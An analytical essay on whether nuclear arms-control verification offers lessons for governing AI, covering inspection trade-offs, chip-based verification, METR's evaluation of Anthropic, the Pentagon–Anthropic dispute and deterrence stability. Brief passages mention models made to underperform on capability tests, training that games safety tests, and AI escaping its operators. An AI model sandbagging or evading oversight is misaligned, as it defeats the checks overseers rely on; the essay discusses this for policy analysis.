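In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. The Americans, who had earlier wanted about twenty, asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert; each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept.

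Experts could not have settled the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 55 percent chance. A 28 percent chance might deter a government with much to lose, but even 55 percent would not satisfy a senator who expected the Soviets to cheat at any odds.

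The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never resolved their differences. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed that summer, did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

### The failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and neither do many other arms control agreements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight of any kind. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would also have little to count, because the same fermentation tank can make vaccine or anthrax, and a country can destroy its stockpile and grow a new one from a few vials.

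After the Soviet Union's cheating came to light, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add checks. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept occasional visits and submit to investigations if another member accused them. The chairman had a complete draft by the spring of 2001. In July the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed.

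American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a determined cheater and would still expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefense laboratories. Both complaints can be true, because a visitor who sees one building for two days may learn a lot about a company's production methods and nothing about a weapons laboratory in another city. That September, reporters revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. A foreign inspector could easily have taken this work for a violation.

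### When no amount of access is right

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically. A state needs enough access to its rival to have a good chance of catching it if it secretly arms. But inspectors also learn other things, and if these are useful enough, the inspecting state will prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the agreement. The two states can't make a deal if the minimum access that makes cheating unattractive is more than the inspected state can safely allow.

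Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition for the minimum is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival notices a program that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most that the deal can offer for compliance. The cheater loses *S* if the rival notices the program or if the program succeeds, because a finished weapon reveals the cheating. *G* is the value of having the new weapon compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the program. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

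With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 60, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, the rival needs at least a 44 percent chance of noticing the program. If the cheater can work faster, so that *λ* is 0.15, the rival needs at least a 76 percent chance. If inspections giving more than a 60 percent chance would reveal too many other secrets, the two states could make a deal about the slower technology but not the faster one. This is a problem for agreements on AI, where developers can make large advances in months.

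If inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, there would always be an acceptable deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The host could let them inspect everything without risk. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the problem arises because inspections can also expose other secrets kept in the same places.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the programs and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would make him easier to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not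 have happened without this trade-off between proving that Iraq had disarmed and keeping Saddam safe. That is probably too strong, since some people in Washington wanted him gone whatever inspectors found.

Inspections can reveal weaknesses that a country wants to hide as much as its strengths. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers worried that if France saw how low the stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

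The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes find a way to check compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants and their stealth and radar technology. In the second round of talks, it suggested monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

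### What there is to check in AI

A government could try to check how many AI chips a rival has, what it trains on them, what the resulting models can do, or how people use those models.

| What to verify | What inspectors could examine | How to cheat | What else inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Sales records, serial numbers, data centers | Smuggle chips or hide a site | The country's total computing power |
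| Training runs | Usage logs, electricity use, records made by the chips | Split up a run or describe it as something else | Training methods |
| Capabilities | Results of tests | Make the model underperform, or improve it afterwards | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Use | Records of requests and responses | Run a copy that keeps no records | Military plans and private data |

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because inspectors can count them and satellites can spot many of the large data centers that hold them. But satellites can't show what the chips are doing, so checking training runs requires some cooperation from the owner. Checking how people use a model is even more intrusive, because AI is dual-use and inspectors would have to look at what people ask the model to do. Vaynman and Volpe say almost all technology is dual-use to some degree.

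Capabilities matter most and are the hardest to verify. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it clearly has that ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or its owner may have trained it to fail. A test therefore sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a government worried about a rival's model needs an upper bound.

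Even an accurate inspection result can soon be out of date. After the inspectors leave, a developer can train the model further, connect it to new software or let it work on each problem for longer. Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, but anyone with the weights can train the model on it. After 1972, the superpowers similarly put more warheads on missiles whose silos they had agreed to limit. But they had to test those missiles in flight, where the other side's radar could follow them, whereas a developer can upgrade a model inside a data center without anyone outside noticing.

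The risk of losing control of an AI system is even harder to test for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR says there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from standard tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She also finds the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

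### Could the chips do the checking?

Baker is more hopeful because he focuses on training runs that need large numbers of specialized chips. He builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The chips' owner would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched that record, ideally without learning the weights or the training data.

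Objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent would remain, but Baker argues that nuclear negotiators overcame objections at least as serious. Countries would have to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. By his rough calculation, inspecting data centers would cost about as much as IAEA inspections, or less. The strongest nuclear verification systems each grew out of a weaker one, so he recommends setting up a limited system for AI early and closing its gaps when governments are willing.

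Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system coped with a similar one. This reasoning is persuasive for each difficulty separately, but no nuclear system had to cope with all of them together. IAEA inspectors visit many civilian plants but have little to do with the great powers' military secrets. START I inspectors handled such secrets, but at a limited number of military sites. AI inspectors might need to visit many commercial data centers that also held the secrets of rival great powers. Baker's conclusion also depends on research into secure chip mechanisms that was unfinished when he wrote. The fewer chips a dangerous model requires, the less inspectors will learn by monitoring large clusters.

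Some of the missing technology is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove which model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that can confirm a calculation without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Inspectors who had tested one model could use such proofs to check that the company was not running a different one. As with the sensor at the missile factory, they would learn one fact and little else.

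Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the response itself. Random checks would be affordable, since proving one response in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 10 percent to a company's computing costs. But the proofs cover only the responses that inspectors know about. A company could run another model on chips it had not declared, so governments would still need to count the chips.

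### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley outlines a possible modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute on specified chips, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs. Neither would have to stop developing AI. The aim would be to give each side some warning of what the other was about to do.

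National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A secretariat run by both governments would receive limited reports from these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, the secretariat could ask for a supervised visit. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

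Daley mainly argues that solving one problem with such a system can make another worse. Suppose the secretariat notices that a Chinese data center ran at full power for two months, though its operator declared no training run. The operator says it was serving customers. Detailed logs could settle the question, but they might also show American companies how their Chinese competitor organizes its computing. China therefore offers a summary, which leaves some doubt. American analysts use their own AI to study the summary and the electricity readings, and learn more about what happened but also about the design of the Chinese model. Once China realizes this, it puts less in its summaries. Members of Congress who oppose the agreement then point to the remaining doubt and demand the full logs.

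Inspections could well expose a rival's AI secrets, but this is not inevitable. The limited inspections under the INF Treaty could have missed some violations, but they gave both sides enough assurance and exposed far fewer secrets than open-ended inspections would have. Proofs built into chips might also provide enough assurance while exposing few secrets. But AI makes such solutions less secure, because a government can store whatever data it receives and analyze it again later with better models. An inspected company would have to consider what its rivals might work out from the data in five years as well as today.

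Another weakness of the reference case is its threshold for declaring training runs, 10²⁶ operations. That threshold would have given China no warning of most of the Claude models released in 2026, but lowering it would mean collecting secrets from many more companies.

Daley says his agreement assumes that both countries want it. Each must value advance warning of the other's plans more than the ability to surprise the other, and neither must expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that did expect this would have a strong reason to keep its training runs secret. The United States has spent four years trying to preserve its lead over China with export controls, so getting both countries to want the agreement may be harder than meeting any technical condition.

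### Inside Anthropic

A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest this as one way out, if both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies off its staff. For AI, this would mean giving auditors comprehensive access to the companies, including their training data, internal discussions and unreleased models.

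In 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, an independent evaluator that took no payment for the work, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on compute, staffing and the use of AI.

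METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had secured the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders therefore know that important evidence exists, but they can't judge it themselves.

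The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

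These were easy conditions for an inspection. Anthropic had invited METR, both are American, and neither was preparing for a possible war with the other. A company would be far more reluctant to give this kind of access to inspectors who might pass what they learned to China. However, inspectors can still see material that is redacted from a public report, and the IAEA also keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential. Governments can accept the IAEA's conclusions partly because a board of 35 countries oversees it and the country under inspection can't edit its reports, whereas Anthropic could edit METR's.

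Full access did not remove the uncertainty, either. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Two teams of AI evaluators could read the same files and reach different conclusions, which rarely happens when two laboratories test a uranium sample. Rival governments would probably each prefer the conclusion that suited them.

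Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgment and companies can copy one another's safety practices. She wrote this six weeks before METR published its heavily redacted assessment. But details that help a competitor make its models safer may also help make them more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped turn chatbots into a huge business.

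## Does it matter that companies rather than states build AI?

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic invited it. If American officials wanted to offer China the same access, they would need the company's consent or a law requiring the company to provide access. Nuclear negotiators rarely had this problem, because the weapons they offered to limit belonged to their own governments.

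### The nuclear monopoly

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but private companies did much of the work. Union Carbide operated a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and gave up any patents. The government owned the plants and everything they produced.

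Neither the companies nor the scientists could veto how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using it on Japan unless the government first offered public terms of surrender. The army held on to the petition, and President Truman probably never saw it.

Congress made the monopoly permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and of the plants that made it. Information about making weapons or fissile material became "restricted data", which was secret from the moment someone thought of it. Anyone who leaked it to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned patents on atomic weapons. Companies stayed on as contractors, and AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory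 for more than forty years without taking a profit. Congress let companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, but never nuclear weapons.

Governments owned their nuclear weapons, so they could easily carry out promises to limit them. President George H. W. Bush needed only to give orders to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. No company sued or lost a product it had hoped to sell to the public. The INF Treaty did let Soviet inspectors monitor a private plant in Utah, where the Hercules company made rocket motors, but Hercules depended on military contracts and could hardly have refused.

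Still, ownership only made limits easier to enforce. The governments that owned nuclear weapons had built more than 60,000 of them by the mid-1980s. Governments have also made treaties that bind private companies, so a government can promise limits on a technology it does not own, as long as it can control the companies that do. IAEA inspectors visit reactors that belong to German and Japanese power companies, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to let international inspectors into private American chemical plants.

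In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and his co-author James McKeon distinguish checks on civilian activity within a country from checks between rival states, and say that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often confuse the two. An AI treaty would probably need both, since the US government could not vouch to China for companies it had not checked itself. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

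### What changes when companies lead

An AI company has to earn back its investors' money, and it does so by getting as many people as possible to use its models. A government could keep a nuclear weapon in a bunker for thirty years and consider the money well spent. In *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing such a powerful and adaptable capability to the public.

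Companies also compete with others in their own country. Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, competed to design better bombs, but the same government funded both and could tell either to stop. If OpenAI holds back a model, its customers can go to Google. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison warned in 2023 that private companies competing for primacy were driving AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that such companies may undervalue national interests.

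The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of the leading AI companies to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The executives can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but they alone may decide to release a model that others later use to do great harm. Many people dislike one person having so much power, whether a president or an executive. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

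The comparison between an AI executive and a president with nuclear launch authority works better for releasing a model than for withholding one. A president who chooses not to launch decides for the whole country, but an executive who withholds a model decides only for one company, and a competitor may release something similar a few months later.

Executives formally answer to boards. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. The company needed their work and Microsoft's money, so the board could not enforce its decision, and Altman was back within five days.

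### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute began over those two limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Officials were also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, apparently the January 3 raid that captured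 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. This label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

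Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck down one of the two designations in August. The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, and Lin said this did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She concluded that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing a critic.

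On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority said the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

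On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request the following week (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse thought on November 20 that it would probably take this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

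The ruling on new versions of Claude points to a difference between Anthropic and the nuclear contractors. The army could use DuPont's plutonium without further help from the company once it was delivered, but a military that relies on Claude needs Anthropic for every improvement, which gives the company continuing influence over what the military can do.

### Would any state tolerate a private superweapon?

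Noah Smith's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who took the Pentagon's side. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson replied that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy the company. Since voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, Thompson concluded that Anthropic must leave the final decisions about its models to elected officials. Otherwise, he argued, the government would have to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

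Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar view in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. He called it insane to let a startup develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise."

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He thinks the Pentagon had good reason not to buy from Anthropic on these terms, but he objects that the government went on to threaten the company's whole business. He argues that AI is less like a nuclear bomb, which does one thing, than like industrialization, which changed the entire economy. Although some factories could make weapons, free countries did not seize them all; they banned or regulated particular dangerous uses. The government could also buy from half a dozen of Anthropic's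 competitors.

History supports Thompson's prediction about how states behave. Congress took fissile material out of private hands within a year of Hiroshima, and no nuclear state has let a company control its bombs. But Thompson's argument depends on AI becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons, and he grants that it isn't yet. He also overstates Anthropic's demand. The company refused to sell its product for two purposes, which is much less than commanding the armed forces.

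Later events have supported Patel's point about competitors. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes the final stage of the move in September. The department seems to have overrun its 180-day deadline by a few weeks, but it did not need to seize anything.

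His comparison with industrialization is less convincing for the worst dangers. Nuclear weapons were a product of industry too, and the American government owned them rather than just regulating their use. For 18 years it also owned all the fissile material. Banning a harmful use works when the police can catch the offender and the damage is limited, but it would do little against an AI system that had already escaped its operators.

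Patel concedes that a private company should not control AI if it alone could build robot armies and had an insurmountable lead, but he expects many companies to compete instead. Smith thinks several companies with such power would be nearly as bad, because governments would then be at the mercy of a few corporate warlords. The situation in 2026 did not look much like that. Anthropic responded to the Pentagon by going to court, and it still needed the government's permission for much of what it did.

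The evidence on whether one company will pull far ahead is mixed. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a short time, which supports Patel's view. But METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, mostly because AI was helping with the research, and a company that gets more of this help than its rivals could extend its lead.

Even if Thompson is right that the state will eventually take control of AI, state control might not make it safer. Nationalization would give each government something to bargain away, as missiles did. But in the United States, the AI would belong to the same government that fought Anthropic to remove limits on military use.

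### Are companies easier to bind than states?

The United States has many ways to pressure an American company, whereas in 1946 it had no way to make Stalin accept inspectors. Patel points out that the federal government controls permits for the new power plants that data centers need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the large technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. The government could quietly make those contracts conditional on the companies dropping Anthropic. A company also has no army, and its executives have to obey the courts.

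This is an advantage over the nuclear case, but the dispute showed some of its limits. Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, and stayed in business. American courts can protect a company from the government, as Lin's ruling did. American pressure also does not directly reach Chinese developers such as Moonshot, so Washington would still have to bargain with Beijing over them.

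The larger problem is what governments choose to use their power for. The United States pushed much harder to get the AI it wanted than to check whether new models were dangerous. Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain for keeping two safety limits, but when the United States issued an order in June 2026 on reviewing AI models before their release, it left the review voluntary.

Patel goes further and argues that a strong AI regulator would be very useful to a would-be despot, because officials could declare a model a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Anthropic has suggested that the most advanced AI may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy, which Patel considers naive. The supply chain law supports his worry, since Congress passed it in 2018 with companies like Huawei in mind and Hegseth used it against Anthropic. But Hegseth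 did this without any AI regulator, so not having one offers little protection. A narrow law that said exactly what officials could demand, and let courts review those demands, would probably be safer than leaving officials to stretch old laws.

### What one company can do alone

Companies can also hold back without a government telling them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

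The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The estimate depends on the group's modeling assumptions, but one would expect a small effect because other companies keep training their models. Anthropic also continues its own smaller experiments, so it may make up some of the time.

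The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the next model harder to steal or less likely to act against its operators, because those benefits don't depend on when the rest of the industry reaches the same level. The delay also sets an example for other companies, though an open agreement among competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law unless the government allowed it.

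Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons bound the whole country, and no competitor could take over the work and sell it. Bush's 1991 withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons brought a matching pledge from Gorbachev eight days later. Amodei, by contrast, can commit only Anthropic. For an AI pause to bind the whole country, the American government would have to order every leading developer to pause, and so far it has been unwilling to require even a review.

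## Does the stability of two nuclear superpowers carry over to many AI developers?

When Anthropic delayed training, its competitors were free to continue. The United States and the Soviet Union had a simpler problem, because each had one main rival and neither gained much by building more warheads beyond a certain point. AI has more developers, and a better model may always be worth having.

### Why the nuclear standoff held

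To win a nuclear war with a surprise attack, a country has to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons at once, because the enemy can fire any that survive at the attacker's cities. Both superpowers made such an attack hopeless by putting missiles in hardened silos, keeping bombers ready to take off and hiding submarines at sea. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy calls this ability to strike back, known as second-strike capability, the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. When both sides have it, neither can protect itself from destruction by the other, a condition known as *mutual vulnerability*. They may still compete and threaten each other, but neither has good reason to strike first.

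*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. With invented values of 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*, winning has to be worth at least 122 if the attack has a 90 percent chance of success, 9,100 if the chance is 10 percent, and 100,000 if it is 1 percent.

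Extra warheads help an attacker only if they raise *π*, and they usually raise it very little. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and 50 would survive an attack. If its rival builds enough new missiles to halve the number that survive, the remaining 25 can still destroy 25 cities. In 1962 the United States had about 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,000, few of which could reach American cities. President Kennedy still could not count on destroying every warhead that could reach them.

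### Two powers or several?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from the 1960s onward that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several. Each knows that the other is its main danger and watches it closely. Neither depends much on its allies, so an ally can't easily drag it into a war. In 1914, by contrast, Germany felt it could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, and Russia and France felt much the same about each other. In the 1930s, several countries threatened by Hitler each hoped that another would stop him.

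The objection is that the two superpowers may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing it, and by most accounts another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

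Even a dangerous standoff can last for decades without a nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 1 percent a year, the superpowers would have had about a 66 percent chance of avoiding it for the 42 years between the first Soviet test and the breakup of the Soviet Union. At 2 percent a year, they would have had a 43 percent chance. Their survival therefore doesn't show that having two powers made the world safe.

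Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because a small arsenal can deter a great power if enough of it would survive an attack. If he was right, the number of rivals matters less when each can retaliate, so it would matter more for AI if a country that falls behind has no comparable protection.

### The arithmetic of larger agreements

An agreement is harder to maintain with more parties. If each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 percent with two parties and 60 percent with ten.

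| Parties | Pairs of parties | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.54 |

Suspicion can start between any two parties. For twelve parties to be as stable as two, each would have to be about 99 percent reliable.

In reality, the parties would not decide independently. An AI company would probably cheat if it saw a competitor cheat, and would be more willing to comply if all the others complied. In the extreme case, where all twelve always made the same choice, there would be a 95 percent chance that all of them complied and a 5 percent chance that all of them cheated.

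Many AI developers share a government. Suppose six are American and six are Chinese, each government has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, and each company has a 99 percent chance of obeying a law that its government enforces. The chance that everyone complies is 80 percent, compared with 54 percent if there were no enforcement and each of the twelve companies had a 95 percent chance of complying. This works only if both governments are willing to regulate their own companies.

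The calculation also counts a single violation as failure, which is often too strict. If each of the NPT's 191 parties had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 18,000. Several members cheated, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and the treaty survived because none of them could overturn the balance of power. An AI agreement could also survive a cheater that was far behind, but perhaps not one at the frontier, if a single developer could gain a decisive lead or release something nobody could control.

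### Is there such a thing as enough AI?

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a nuclear weapon's strategic value is nearly all-or-nothing, because even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They point to the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, in which Israel and the United States tried to keep Iran from getting even a crude bomb. AI is more like aircraft carriers or engines, whose usefulness depends on how well they perform.

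Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. Reaching that point depends on how well the weapons are protected as well as how many there are, since a few bombs that an enemy could destroy on the ground deter less than a few hidden in submarines. AI has no comparable point beyond which further advances add little, so negotiators would struggle to find a level of AI at which both sides were content to stop.

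But gradual gains give countries less reason to panic. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, a government that falls behind has time to catch up. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, predicts that advanced AI will develop this way, in many small steps. He expects faster progress in some fields than in others, and years of testing and manufacturing before discoveries become usable power. If he is right, no single moment would give one country complete dominance.

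Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, although they consider the idea unproven.

### If a lead became permanent

An AI lead could last if AI took over the research that improves AI. A country three months behind would normally have three months of progress to make up. If the leader's AI sped up research tenfold, the same three months would amount to two and a half years of progress at the normal pace, and the leader might pull away before its rivals could copy its work.

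With such a lead, a country might escape mutual vulnerability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defense. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines and that fake images could mislead satellites.

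Countermeasures may not be enough if only one side can keep improving them. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily, because it could not upgrade its forces fast enough. A Lawfare piece argues the opposite, that weapons technology has always spread quickly to other capable countries, so the AI competition has no end point.

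The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a lead in AI can last, since open-weight models are only a few months behind but AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A government may act on the hope of a permanent lead even if it can't get one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal and neither expected to win by building more. A country that expects to dominate AI has no such reason to accept parity. Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and in May 2026 Anthropic called for the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

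The country that is behind can't safely wait either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser of the race has no second strike, and it also suffers the disaster if the winner fails to control its AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage
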